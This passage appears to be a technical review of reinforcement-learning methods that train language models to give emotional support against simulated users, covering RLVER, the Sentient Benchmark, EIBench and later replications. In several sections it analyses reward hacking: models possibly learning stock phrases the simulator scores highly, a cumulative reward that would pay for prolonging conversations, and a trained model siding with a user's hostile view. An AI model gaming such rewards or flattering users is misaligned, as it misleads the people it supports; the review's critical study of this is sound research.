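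It would matter a lot whether the algorithm added up the scores after every reply or used only the final one. Suppose it added them up, and a supporting model gained ten points with each reply from a start of 40. The score would reach 100 with the sixth reply, when the simulated user would say goodbye, and the total would be 50 + 60 + 70 + 80 + 90 + 100 = 450. A model that instead held the user at 90 until the eighth reply would collect 50 + 60 + 70 + 80 + 90 + 90 + 90 + 90 = 620, so it would earn more by keeping the user talking than by satisfying them. With the final reward alone, the first model gets 1.0 and the second gets 0.9, which is much closer to what Wang and colleagues say they want. The final reward is therefore the more plausible reading, perhaps with the earlier scores recorded but not added to it.

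It is also unclear whether the turn limit was eight or ten. The two figures would be consistent if training used eight turns and testing used ten, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether this was the case. Training with the shorter limit would make early progress more important, since the model would have two fewer turns to recover from a bad start.

The lower bound also varies. The description of the training loop gives a score of zero or less as an example of when a conversation should stop, but the simulated user's prompt has the person leave when the score drops below 10. For PPO, this changes the reward by less than 0.1. It could matter more for GRPO, because the scores in a group of failed conversations may differ by only a few points anyway.

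These details come from the July 2025 preprint. The abstract of the 2026 conference version describes the method in the same terms but gives no turn limit or reward formula. Wang and colleagues have released their code, training scripts and trained models, including RLVER's *GRPO-thinking*, which was trained with GRPO and the thinking prompt. For anyone repeating the experiment, the scripts are a better source than the preprint for the turn limit and the handling of per-turn scores, since changing either could produce a noticeably different model.

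## What models scored and what training changed

### The 2025 ranking

Zhang and colleagues published scores for 18 models in May 2025. DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated users, and each model talked with all 100 of them. The table lists each model's average final emotion score and how many of its conversations ended at the top of the scale (successes) and how many ended below 10 (failures). It also gives each model's rank on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer from two models.

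| Rank | Model | Score | Successes | Failures | Arena rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | GPT-4o-Latest (March 2025) | 79.9 | 51 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | GPT-4.1 | 68.2 | 35 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | Gemini2.5-Flash-Think | 65.9 | 35 | 19 | 3 |
| 4 | Gemini2.5-Pro (March 2025) | 62.9 | 34 | 25 | 1 |
| 5 | o3 | 62.7 | 32 | 14 | 2 |
| 6 | GPT-4.5-Preview | 62.7 | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| 7 | Gemini2.0-Flash-Think | 62.3 | 23 | 23 | 7 |
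| 8 | Claude3.7-Think | 61.3 | 23 | 19 | 21 |
| 9 | Claude3.7 | 54.8 | 19 | 24 | 30 |
| 10 | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 54.4 | 19 | 23 | 7 |
| 11 | DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7 | 31 | 28 | 10 |
| 12 | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37.6 | 5 | 39 | 18 |
| 13 | o4-mini | 35.9 | 10 | 48 | 10 |
| 14 | Llama3.3-70B | 33.3 | 7 | 47 | 56 |
| 15 | Gemini2.0-Flash | 32.9 | 8 | 45 | 10 |
| 16 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 31.8 | 7 | 51 | 45 |
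| 17 | o1 | 29.0 | 5 | 51 | 12 |
| 18 | Qwen2.5-72B | 19.1 | 4 | 70 | 56 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were released seven months apart but rank near opposite ends of the table. Some models with similar averages have different records. DeepSeek-R1 fully satisfied 31 users and drove away 28, while GPT-4.5-Preview fully satisfied 23, drove away 15, and averaged nine points higher. DeepSeek-V3 did poorly as a supporting model, so it doesn't seem to reward replies just for resembling its own.

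Models that people prefer on Arena mostly do well with the simulated users too. The rank correlation between the 18 models' Sentient and Arena scores is about 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A few models rank very differently on the two. GPT-4.1 is ninth on Arena and second by Sentient score, and Claude3.7-Think rises from 21st to eighth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that social cognition is "orthogonal" to general helpfulness, or unrelated to it, but the correlation is too strong to support that.

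Wang and colleagues quote the top five from a newer edition of the ranking, dated 9 June 2025. A June version of Gemini2.5-Pro leads with 82.4, almost 20 points more than the March version, and GPT-4o-Latest is second with an unchanged 79.9. The 2026 papers that use the benchmark report their own runs instead of citing a later edition. The ranking therefore shows how models from late 2024 and early 2025 compared, and can't be used to choose a model today.

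### RLVER's results

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is related to the last-place model but much smaller. It scored 13.3 before training. The table compares the original model with the four trained versions on the Sentient Benchmark and in the small-talk setting.

| Model | Support: score | Successes | Failures | Small talk: score | Successes | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
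| Untrained | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 | 27% | 58% |
| PPO, no thinking | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 | 39% | 37% |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 | 52% | 30% |
| GRPO, no thinking | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 | 34% | 40% |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 | 45% | 42% |

The best version, trained using PPO with thinking, gained almost 66 points on emotional support and scored within a point of GPT-4o-Latest. GPT-4o-Latest still fully satisfied more users, 51% compared with 42%.

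In small talk, the same version gained 24 points but still drove away 30% of its users. GPT-4o-Latest scored 80.9 there and the June Gemini2.5-Pro 83.3. RLVER's best model scored 16.5 points higher than o3 on support but 21 points lower in small talk. The small model is therefore close to the leading commercial ones only in the kind of conversation it practised. Its gain in small talk suggests that it also learned something more general, although DeepSeek-V3 plays the users in that setting as well.

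Thinking added 17.5 points under PPO but only 3.7 under GRPO. Wang and colleagues interpret the table as showing that GRPO is more stable and that PPO can reach higher scores. They report only one training run for each version, and the test has only 100 conversations, so the difference between 42 and 34 successes could easily be chance. The improvement over the untrained model is far too large to be explained by chance.

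Training on one kind of task can damage a model's other abilities, so Wang and colleagues also ran three standard tests. MATH500 has 500 math problems, LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

| Model | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
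| PPO, no thinking | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO, thinking | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, no thinking | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO, thinking | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

All four versions did slightly worse at mathematics and slightly better at programming. The biggest drop in mathematics, 2.6 points, amounts to 13 problems out of 500. Instruction-following improved a little in the versions without thinking and declined a little in those with it. None of these declines looks serious, and learning to console people probably didn't cause the gains in programming.

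### How the replies changed

To find out what the model had learned, Wang and colleagues had a language model rate the conversations from 1 to 5 on five abilities:

- empathic depth, which means recognising complex feelings and putting them into precise, warm words
- core insight, which means connecting what the user has said into a picture of their situation and unmet needs
- solution crafting, which means offering suggestions that the user feels able to carry out
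- dialogue guidance, which means steering from venting towards problem-solving at the user's pace
- style adaptability, which means changing role and tone to suit the user.

All four trained versions beat the untrained model on all five measures. PPO with thinking scored 3.56 for empathic depth and 3.44 for core insight, compared with 3.10 and 3.02 for GRPO with thinking. On the empathic depth scale, a 3 means linking the user's emotion to the event that caused it, and a 4 requires naming a deeper feeling that the user hasn't stated, such as a sense of injustice behind the disappointment. The best version's score falls about halfway between the two.

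PPO without thinking had the highest rating for solution crafting, 3.77, but the lowest emotion score of the four versions. Good suggestions evidently raise these simulated users' emotion scores less than understanding does. This fits the users' hidden intentions, since only 15 of the 100 want advice.

Wang and colleagues also followed the model's behaviour during training. DeepSeek-V3 read each reply and marked which of 11 support strategies it contained. The strategies fall into five groups:

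| Group | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Praise | Praising the user's qualities, positive thoughts or actions |
| Deep empathy | Restating the problem, grasping the hidden intention, agreeing by self-disclosure, telling a story of the supporter's own |
| Emotional venting | Inviting the user to talk, helping them let out negative feelings |
| Advice | Advice specific to the user's situation |
| Problem analysis | Analysis of the user's issue |

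Praise and deep empathy both became much more common. With PPO, the figure for deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53 with thinking, but reached only 2.1 without it. Advice stayed below 1.1 in every run. Wang and colleagues define these figures as the proportion of turns in which a strategy appears, but a proportion can't exceed 1, so they are more likely counts per conversation. The deep empathy group contains four strategies, while the advice group contains one. If the figures are sums over each group, this difference explains some of the gap between deep empathy and advice, but not the growth in deep empathy from 0.8 to 6.53.

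The last strategy in the deep empathy group is telling a story from one's own life. This is an odd thing to encourage in a language model, which has to make the story up. The group total doesn't show how often models did this.

For each strategy, Wang and colleagues then calculated a contribution, which is the average change in the emotion score over the replies that used it:

SC = (1/N) × Σ EmoChange(sᵢ)

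N is the number of times the strategy appeared, and EmoChange(sᵢ) is the score change after the i-th of those replies. Early in training, nearly every strategy, including the empathetic ones, had a negative contribution. For PPO with thinking, the contribution of advice rose from about −4 to above zero. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned when and how to give advice, rather than just giving more or less of it.

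That may be right, but the formula can't separate the effects of strategies used in the same reply. Suppose a reply praises the user, suggests a next step and raises the score by 6 points. The formula credits both praise and advice with +6, even if the user liked the praise and only tolerated the suggestion. As replies improve overall, the measured contribution of any strategy they use tends to rise. To isolate the effect of advice, the researchers would have to give the same simulated user two versions of a reply, one with the advice and one without.

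A third measure places each version on a map of conversational style. One axis runs from −5 for solution-oriented to +5 for empathy-oriented, and the other from −5 for structured to +5 for creative. The untrained model starts below −3 on both. PPO with thinking ends at +4.08 on the empathy axis and GRPO with thinking at +3.92. PPO with thinking also moves from −1.17 to +0.83 on the creative axis by step 350, as its replies change from bullet points to prose. This puts the small model just inside the creative and empathetic quarter, which Zhang and colleagues found mostly empty when they mapped the leading commercial models of early 2025.

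The style map places the model as a strong problem-solver before training, but the strategy counts show that it rarely gave specific advice even then. The untrained model may have given generic tips, which don't count as advice "specific to the client's situation", or it may have done so little else that even a small amount of advice dominated. Either way, the change came mainly from adding empathy and praise, and much less from cutting back on advice. None of these measures tests whether the extra praise was deserved.

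### The argument about length

Reinforcement learning sometimes trains models to write longer answers because those answers score higher. Wang and colleagues checked for this by plotting emotion scores and token counts throughout training. The model trained using PPO with thinking at first wrote less than the one trained using PPO without thinking, and its token count rose only after its emotion score was already clearly higher. With GRPO, the thinking model wrote less than the non-thinking model for most of the run. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model didn't get its scores by writing longer answers.

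The 2025 ranking also suggests that models don't score well just by writing more. GPT-4o-Latest used about 3,300 tokens per conversation and came first, while o3 used about 13,300 and came fifth. This evidence against length is fairly convincing, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts. Wang and colleagues go further and describe the result as resistance to reward hacking and as a "genuinely empathetic style". However, a model could produce the same curves with short replies if it learned a few phrases that DeepSeek-V3 reliably scores highly.

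### Weak points in the evidence

Besides playing the users in both training and the test, DeepSeek-V3 labels the strategies. If it overrates a certain kind of sentence, the model learns to write that sentence, and the labels may well record it as deep empathy. (The scores also drop when a stricter version of the simulated user does the testing.)

The figures for GRPO with thinking are also inconsistent. Its score on the Sentient Benchmark is 72.0 in the main table but 77.7 in the discussion of style, and its learning curve peaks at 83.8, the highest value in the paper. The 83.8 is the least informative of the three because the learning curves use a random sample of 30 test scenarios, and the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck. That doesn't explain the gap between 72.0 and 77.7, which could come from testing the model at two different stages of training.

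Very little evidence supports the claim that PPO has a higher ceiling than GRPO. With thinking, PPO leads by 7.2 points if GRPO's correct score is 72.0, but by only 1.5 if it is 77.7. On the 30 scenarios, GRPO scores higher, at 83.8 to PPO's 79.7.

### Later tests by other groups

Several groups have since used RLVER as a baseline for their own methods. Their comparisons are useful because they use other models, other simulators or human raters, but each group had a reason to want its own method to score higher than RLVER.

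*Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. The group, mostly at Alibaba, used the RLVER reward to train a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and repeated the training three times. DeepSeek-V3 again played the users during training. On the Sentient Benchmark, the untrained model scored 53.9, and the three trained versions scored 70.0, 72.2 and 73.8. The improvement is repeatable, but it averaged 18 points instead of 66 because the newer model started with a much higher score. Training runs with the same settings also differed by almost four points, which is another reason not to read much into small gaps between single runs.

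Wei and colleagues also tested the model on ESC-Eval, where a specialised grading model rates conversations with 331 role-played help-seekers from 0 to 4. The average rose slightly with training, from 2.39 to 2.49. The result on EIBench also improved. On ESConv, a dataset of human support conversations, the trained model's replies overlapped a little less with what the human supporters wrote, and it matched their choice of strategy 16.7% of the time, down from 17.6%. These declines matter little because the training did not aim to imitate human supporters.

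Three human annotators rated conversations from 100 scenarios for overall support on a scale from 0 to 4, without knowing which model had taken part. The untrained model averaged 2.3, and the model trained with RLVER averaged 3.0. This is the best evidence so far that people also see an improvement, although the annotators were reading conversations with a simulated user rather than seeking support themselves.

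Wei and colleagues also print a conversation in which the RLVER-trained model does badly. The simulated user is a 23-year-old illustrator whose partner belittles her work. Her hidden wish is to be recognised as an artist and to reflect on what she expects from the relationship. The RLVER-trained model endorses her hostile view of her partner, and her emotion score falls from 40 to 10. The score ends at 45 with the untrained model, which gives generic advice, and at 98 with a model trained using Wei and colleagues' own method. They chose the example to showcase that method, so we can't infer from it how common the failure is, but it shows that taking the user's side doesn't always please the simulator.

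The gains were much smaller in a second comparison. In *EmoLLM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3-8B with RLVER and tested it on four kinds of conversation, using simulated users and a model as judge. The success rate is the share of conversations that reach a satisfactory emotional resolution.

| Type of conversation | Untrained | RLVER | Prompting with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
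| Everyday emotional situations | 88.7% | 91.1% | 91.3% |
| Technical support | 77.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Medical questions | 89.2% | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| Comments on academic papers | 83.4% | 86.6% | 86.4% |

With 100 scenarios of each type, the gains come to about two to four more successful conversations per type. The last column shows ICL-AIF, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and uses feedback from another model to refine its replies. It did about as well as RLVER. Most of these conversations went well even without training, so the test can't distinguish good methods very well. Still, the result suggests that prompting may also provide much of what RLVER teaches, at least for a newer model.

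Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results, in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*. They tested RLVER on the original Qwen2.5-7B, with three newer models as judges. They also used two further benchmarks. EQBench3 tests emotional intelligence through role-play and transcript analysis, and EMPA assesses whether a whole conversation improves a simulated person's state efficiently and steadily. Each cell gives the untrained model's score, followed by RLVER's.

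| Judge | Sentient Benchmark | EQBench3 | EMPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 → 46.5 | 42.5 → 44.2 | 15.4 → 26.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.6 → 53.1 | 43.4 → 44.0 | 16.0 → 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 → 65.0 | 32.1 → 32.0 | 23.0 → 19.2 |

On the Sentient Benchmark, RLVER still gains between 33 and 46 points, so the training didn't merely fit the model to DeepSeek-V3. But the scores are well below what Wang and colleagues reported. Huang and colleagues mark one rival method as their own reproduction but not RLVER, so they probably tested a model that the Tencent group had released. If it was the GRPO version with thinking, its reported score was 72.0, and even the highest score from any judge is seven points lower.

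The other two columns are more worrying. Scores on EQBench3 barely changed under any judge, and scores on EMPA rose under one judge and fell under two. A model that had become generally better at understanding people should have improved on both. More likely, RLVER mostly taught a way of talking that works in Sentient-style conversations. EQBench3 also includes tasks quite unlike consoling someone, so its flat scores are weaker evidence for this than the lack of a consistent gain on EMPA.

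Huang and colleagues replaced RLVER's reward with grades for each reply, based on criteria that a trained model rewrites at every turn. The resulting model scored 91.4 on the Sentient Benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, nearly twice RLVER's 46.5. Some training settings also differed, but rewarding a model for the final emotion score doesn't seem to be the best way to raise that score.

They also asked 15 annotators with a background in psychology or a related field to pick the best of three replies, without telling them which model wrote each one. The annotators chose Huang and colleagues' model 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6% and MICA, another method for training emotional support, 23.9%. On the Sentient Benchmark, MICA had scored 18 to 32 points higher than RLVER, depending on the judge, but the annotators chose the two about equally often. The untrained model wasn't one of the options,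 so this comparison can't show whether RLVER improved on it.

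## Other ways of scoring the simulated user

RLVER rewards a supporting model once per conversation, with a score that mostly reflects how much the simulated user liked the chat. EIBench tracks negative emotion and the relationship separately, and uses both the changes after every reply and the final result in training. Some other groups use a separate model, rather than the simulated user, to do the scoring.

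### Four kinds of conversation

SAGE only tests how a model treats someone who has come for support. Zhu, Huang and colleagues argue that managing emotions also includes handling pressure, making up for a mistake and building a relationship with a stranger. EIBench has 2,222 scenarios, 2,009 for training and 213 for testing, and they fall into four kinds:

| Kind | What the supporting model has to manage | Source of the situation | Example | Test scenarios |
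| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support | The user's emotion | An event in the user's life | The user lost her job after eight years and hasn't told her family | 51 |
| Defence | Its own boundary and tone | Pressure from the user | A customer demands a refund after the deadline | 64 |
| Repair | The user's trust | The model's own mistake | The model plays a partner who forgot an anniversary | 52 |
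| Charm | Its own attempt to build rapport | The model starts the conversation | The model plays a student meeting a reserved new roommate | 46 |

The simulated user's profile covers their background, speaking style, rules of behaviour and goal. The supporting model also gets a profile, which covers its role, the facts available to it and what it should achieve. This profile gives the model much more guidance than the single sentence in SAGE.

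People wrote or collected the stories behind the test scenarios. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro only put them into the profile format, and the researchers then checked each one by hand. The test stories therefore have a firmer basis than SAGE's, which a language model invents from a few random seeds, but a language model still proposes the numbers that determine the scores. Gemini wrote the training scenarios from random combinations of a situation, a relationship, an emotional intensity and a personality. To keep the two sets separate, the researchers removed combinations that occur in the test set. They also had Gemini compare each new scenario with the three most similar test scenarios, and rewrote any duplicates.

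### Two numbers and three anchors

Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the aim is to lower the negative emotion score and raise the relationship score. In support scenarios, negative emotion means sadness or despair about what has happened, and the relationship score measures how far the person feels heard, comforted and safe. In the other three kinds of scenario, negative emotion is closer to anger, resentment or dislike.

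EIBench scores the simulated user's emotion and trust separately, while SAGE's single score partly mixes them. Someone whose mother is seriously ill can remain very sad while coming to trust the supporting model, and EIBench can record both. The separation may be less clean in practice, because the printed simulator prompt labels the numbers "anger" and "trust" in every kind of scenario. The simulator model may therefore have to record a grieving person's sadness as anger.

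Every scenario gives each number three anchors, which are its starting value, its final value after a good conversation and its final value after a clear failure. Gemini proposes these anchors using a rubric that ties each range to visible behaviour. For example, a negative emotion score of 41 to 60 means the user is visibly upset and pushes back, while 81 to 100 means personal attacks, ultimatums or a refusal to reply. A second language model checks that the anchors fit the story and that a good conversation could reach the success anchor.

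Zhu, Huang and colleagues deliberately make the success anchor realistic rather than ideal. For the customer who wants a refund, success means ending up less frustrated and still willing to talk, even if unhappy with the refusal. The starting anchor for the relationship averages 46 in support scenarios but only 10 in repair scenarios, so the same final value could be poor in one and excellent in the other.

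To make the results comparable, the researchers measure how far each number has moved towards success or failure. For a number that ends at x:

f(x) = (x − start) / (success − start), if x moved towards success

f(x) = −(x − start) / (failure − start), if x moved towards failure

The result can't go above 1 or below −1. The final score is a weighted average of the two results:

score = λ · f(relationship) + (1 − λ) · f(negative emotion)

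In training, λ is 0.5, so negative emotion and the relationship count equally. Suppose negative emotion starts at 75, has a success anchor of 30 and ends at 45. It has fallen 30 of the 45 points needed, so f is 30/45, or 0.67. The relationship starts at 20, has a success anchor of 50 and ends at 35. It has gained 15 of the 30 points needed, so f is 0.5. The score is (0.67 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.58.

Now suppose the same conversation goes badly. Negative emotion rises from 75 to 85, with a failure anchor of 95, and the relationship falls from 20 to 15, with a failure anchor of 0. The two results are −0.5 and −0.25, and the score is −0.375. Ten extra points of negative emotion give −0.5, but ten fewer would have given only 0.22, because the starting value is much closer to the failure anchor than to the success anchor. Upset users start near the top of the scale, so a model may often lose more by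 making them angrier than it gains by calming them to the same degree.

Because the score has an upper limit of 1, making the user happier doesn't raise it once both numbers have reached their success anchors. RLVER's reward keeps rising until the user's mood is perfect, which gives the supporting model more incentive to keep pleasing them.

### How much a reply can change

SAGE gives the simulator model little guidance on the size of a change, whereas EIBench's prompt has it choose a tier first:

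| Tier | Change in each number | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 1 to 2 points | The reply acknowledges the user's point but is generic, or contains a minor misstep |
| Medium | 3 to 5 points | The reply deals concretely with the user's concern, or clearly mishandles it |
| Large | 6 to 8 points | The reply really changes the user's stance or provokes a strong negative reaction |
| Extreme | 8 to 10 points | Rare events, such as an insult, total dismissal or a breakthrough |

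Large improvements normally require several good replies beforehand. In the example above, the success anchor for negative emotion is 45 points below the starting score. Eight replies at the top of the medium tier would lower the score by only 40 points, so even consistently good replies would leave it five points short of the anchor at the eight-turn limit.

The prompt also makes users harder to win over with stock phrases. A strategy loses its effect after the second or third use. If negative emotion is above 60, vague kindness has less effect, and only content about the user's situation can calm the user. Lecturing, overlong replies and typical chatbot phrasing should lower the score. By default the conversation continues, so one kind sentence isn't enough to end it successfully.

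Before choosing the changes, the simulator model writes down the user's most pressing need and whether the reply addressed it, comments on the reply's quality, and checks whether the reply added anything new. It produces this reflection, both changes, the user's next message and the decision to stop or continue in a single call, while SAGE needs two calls for the same work.

The tiers narrow the simulator model's discretion, but the model still has to judge whether a reply is "generic" or deals "concretely" with a concern, and a lenient judgement can turn +2 into +5.

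### Moving credit between replies

To tackle the credit assignment problem, Zhu, Huang and colleagues turn the changes after each reply into a turn-level reward:

turn-level reward = ½ · (fall in negative emotion / 100) + ½ · (rise in relationship / 100)

A reply that lowers negative emotion by 6 points and improves the relationship by 4 gets 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05.

Their training method, Centered Turn-Credit GRPO (CTC-GRPO), combines this with the final score:

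1. The supporting model has eight conversations about the same scenario, and each gets a final score.
2. As in ordinary GRPO, the program turns each score into an advantage for the whole conversation, here called the outcome advantage.
3. Within each conversation, it subtracts the average turn-level reward from each reply's turn-level reward. This is the "centering" in the name.
4. It multiplies the difference by 15 and adds it to the outcome advantage.

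The factor of 15 is needed because outcome advantages are usually around 1, while the centred turn-level rewards are only a few hundredths. For example, a conversation with four replies might have an outcome advantage of 0.5, meaning it went better than average, and an average turn-level reward of 0.015.

| Reply | Negative emotion | Relationship | Turn-level reward | Minus the average | Times 15 | Final advantage |
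| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −6 | +4 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.525 | 1.025 |
| 2 | −2 | +2 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.075 | 0.575 |
| 3 | +5 | −3 | −0.04 | −0.055 | −0.825 | −0.325 |
| 4 | −4 | +2 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.225 | 0.725 |

Ordinary GRPO would give all four replies an advantage of 0.5, making the third more likely even though it upset the user. Here the third reply gets a negative advantage, and the first gets twice the advantage it would get under ordinary GRPO. The four advantages still average 0.5 because the centred rewards add up to zero, so the conversation's overall weight still depends on its final score.

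Without centring, every reply in this conversation would get an extra 0.225. An addition like this can change the sign of a conversation's advantage. Suppose another conversation ended slightly worse than average, with an outcome advantage of −0.2, and its turn-level rewards averaged 0.02. The addition would be 0.3, which would raise its average advantage to +0.1. Training would then reinforce a conversation with a below-average final score. This happens more often as the model improves, because most conversations then have positive turn-level rewards.

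The method still favours replies with an immediate benefit. A question that upsets the user slightly but brings out a crucial detail gets less credit than the replies around it, though the outcome advantage partly offsets this. In a conversation with an outcome advantage of 0.5 and an average turn-level reward of 0.015, a question with a turn-level reward of −0.01 has a combined advantage of 0.5 + 15 × (−0.025), or 0.125, so training still makes it slightly more likely.

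A second change reduces how much GRPO exaggerates small differences between scores. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, and Zhu, Huang and colleagues set a minimum of 0.1 for that divisor. If four conversations score 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, ordinary GRPO gives the best one an advantage of 1.34, while the minimum reduces it to 0.3. A little noise from the simulator model therefore affects training less.

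### What EIBench training achieved

Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with the larger Qwen3-Max as the simulator. For the 8B model, each training step took up to 1,024 simulator calls for 128 conversations. The whole run had 250 steps and lasted about 29 hours on eight GPUs, and Qwen3-Max processed around 307 million tokens.

The researchers report EIBench scores on a scale from −100 to 100. They also tested the models on the Sentient Benchmark and on EQBench3, which gives a rubric score and an Elo rating of the kind used in chess.

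| Model | EIBench | Sentient Benchmark | EQBench3 rubric score | EQBench3 Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | −22.4 | 16.3 | 73.5 | 745 |
| Qwen3-8B, CTC-GRPO | +22.4 | 28.7 | 80.1 | 901 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | +3.4 | 27.5 | 74.3 | 948 |
| Qwen3-32B, CTC-GRPO | +28.7 | 39.6 | 84.5 | 1150 |

Before training, the smaller model made simulated users feel worse on EIBench; afterwards, it made them feel clearly better. It scored nearly as high as Claude-Sonnet-4.6, which led the original ranking of 15 models with +23.0, and the trained 32B model scored higher than Claude. But unlike Claude, both trained models had been trained with the same simulator model used in the test. Their gains are smaller, though still large, when a different simulator model plays the users.

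The results on the other two benchmarks are better evidence of a general improvement. EQBench3 has a different format and a different judge, and both models improved on it. In tests by Huang and colleagues, RLVER barely changed EQBench3 scores. The paper's headline 20.9% improvement on EQBench3 for the 8B model is the rise in its Elo rating from 745 to 901. A percentage means little here because Elo ratings have no natural zero. The 6.6-point rise in the model's rubric score is a fairer measure.

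The Sentient scores are harder to interpret. Zhu, Huang and colleagues measured 16.3 for the untrained Qwen3-8B, but Wei and colleagues reported 53.9 for a model of the same name on the same benchmark. The prompt, the thinking mode or the version of the simulator model may have differed. The 12.4-point gain that Zhu, Huang and colleagues found is still meaningful within their paper, but it shouldn't be compared with the 18 points that Wei and colleagues gained using RLVER's reward.

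To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers trained the 8B model again with one part missing each time:

| Version | Charm | Defence | Repair | Support | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | +14.6 | −21.4 | −35.9 | −43.3 | −22.4 |
| Full method | +37.8 | +0.2 | +15.6 | +43.5 | +22.4 |
| No turn-level reward | +22.6 | −16.0 | −14.1 | −6.2 | −4.9 |
| No centring | +14.2 | −2.0 | +7.8 | +23.6 | +10.0 |
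| No minimum standard deviation | +37.2 | −11.1 | +10.1 | +30.2 | +14.4 |

The version without turn-level rewards learns only from the final score, as RLVER does. It gained 17.5 points, compared with 44.8 for the full method, and stopped improving after about 80 steps. This is the strongest evidence in the paper for rewarding the change in score after each reply. RLVER uses a different score and different scenarios, so this result doesn't test it directly.

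Centring also seems important. Without it, the model did no better in charm scenarios than before training, and worse than the version with no turn-level reward. The minimum standard deviation made the smallest difference, eight points, which is also the least certain because each version was trained only once. Zhu, Huang and colleagues also tried different values for the factor of 15. Scores were best between 10 and 15, and dropped at 20.

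Even the full method only reached +0.2 in defence scenarios, the kind in which all 15 models of the original ranking scored below zero.

Training had little effect on other abilities. The biggest drops were on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, where the 8B model fell from 70.0 to 67.9 and the 32B model from 73.3 to 69.6. The larger drop equals about one problem. Scores for science questions, programming and following instructions changed by less than two points.

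The replies also changed in length. The untrained 8B model's replies grew longer over a conversation, from 78 characters in the first to 161 in the eighth. After training, they peaked at 130 characters in the third turn and then became shorter. Zhu, Huang and colleagues point out that the reward has no explicit length objective. The formula doesn't, but the simulator model is prompted to penalise overlong replies, so it probably rewarded the shorter ones.

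### Grading by a separate model

In EIBench, the simulated user still reports its own state. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three language models. One plays the supporter, another plays the person seeking support but keeps no mood score, and a third, the rewarder, grades the supporter's replies.

The rewarder gives each reply 0 to 5 points for empathy (E), information quality (I), naturalness (H) and strategy (S). The reward is

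r = (0.1E + 0.1I + 0.1H + 0.2S) / 2.5

Strategy counts twice as much as empathy, information or naturalness. A reply with 4 points for empathy, 3 for information, 4 for naturalness and 3 for strategy gets 1.7 / 2.5, or 0.68.

These grades feed into a tree search, which tries several ways of continuing the same conversation. At each point, the search picks one of eight support strategies, favouring those that have done well or that it has rarely tried. The supporter model writes a reply using this strategy, the seeker model answers, and the conversation continues for up to three more turns. The search averages the grades of these later replies to estimate the strategy's value, and uses the same average to update the values of the choices that led there. If a strategy had a value of 0.5 from one earlier attempt and the new attempt averages 0.7, its value becomes 0.6.

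The supporting model then learns to choose each strategy roughly in proportion to the total reward of the endings it can lead to. If asking a question could lead to endings with a total reward of 3, and giving advice to endings with a total of 1, a perfectly trained model would ask the question 75% of the time. Most reinforcement learning methods would push it towards always asking. Zou and colleagues want to keep some variety, since people don't always need the same strategy.

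This accounts for the delayed benefit of a good question more directly than EIBench does. The question's value comes from the quality of the replies that follow, even if the seeker's first reaction is cool. But the grades only measure how good the replies look to the rewarder, a weakness that led Zhang, Ma and colleagues to make the simulated user the judge in SAGE.

The trained model chose the same strategy as the human supporter in 65.1% of the test turns from ESConv, compared with 61.2% for Claude 3.5. Human experts preferred the trained model's replies overall in 48.5% of cases and GPT-4o's in 16.3%, and the rest were ties. As in EIBench, feedback from within the conversation made a big difference. Without supervision of the intermediate steps, the model's F1 score for strategy choice, which combines precision and recall, fell from 63.6 to 47.5.

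### Four answers instead of a number

A judge can also sort the seeker's condition into a few categories, as Deng and colleagues did in 2023 with a multiple-choice question. Zhu, Dou and colleagues use a version for testing in which GPT-5 chooses after each turn whether the seeker feels worse, feels the same, feels better, or has had the problem solved. The program again averages ten samples, which gives a finer score than a single answer.

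Four categories are easier to apply consistently than a scale from 0 to 100, but the wording causes a problem because "better" means better than after the previous turn, and the scores aren't added up over the conversation. In one printed example, the seeker is anxious about two close friends who have fallen out, and DeepSeek-R1, as the supporter, helps her write a message to them. The judge gives three negative scores and then 0.5 seven times in a row. During those seven turns, the seeker reports feeling calmer, and the two friends agree to talk. The conversation still counts as a failure because the score never reaches the threshold within ten turns.

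In SAGE, seven gains of five points would have raised the score by 35. Here the same gains leave it at 0.5, and only solving the problem can raise it much further. This probably contributed to the 0% success rate of GPT-5 and the other untrained models in that test, although it doesn't explain why the trained models did better.

### Looking ahead

*Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and Wang, 2025) presents a method called RLFF-ESC. Language models simulate how a conversation might continue after a reply, and the score of that continuation serves as the reward. The supporting model writes its replies freely, without first having to pick a strategy from a fixed list.

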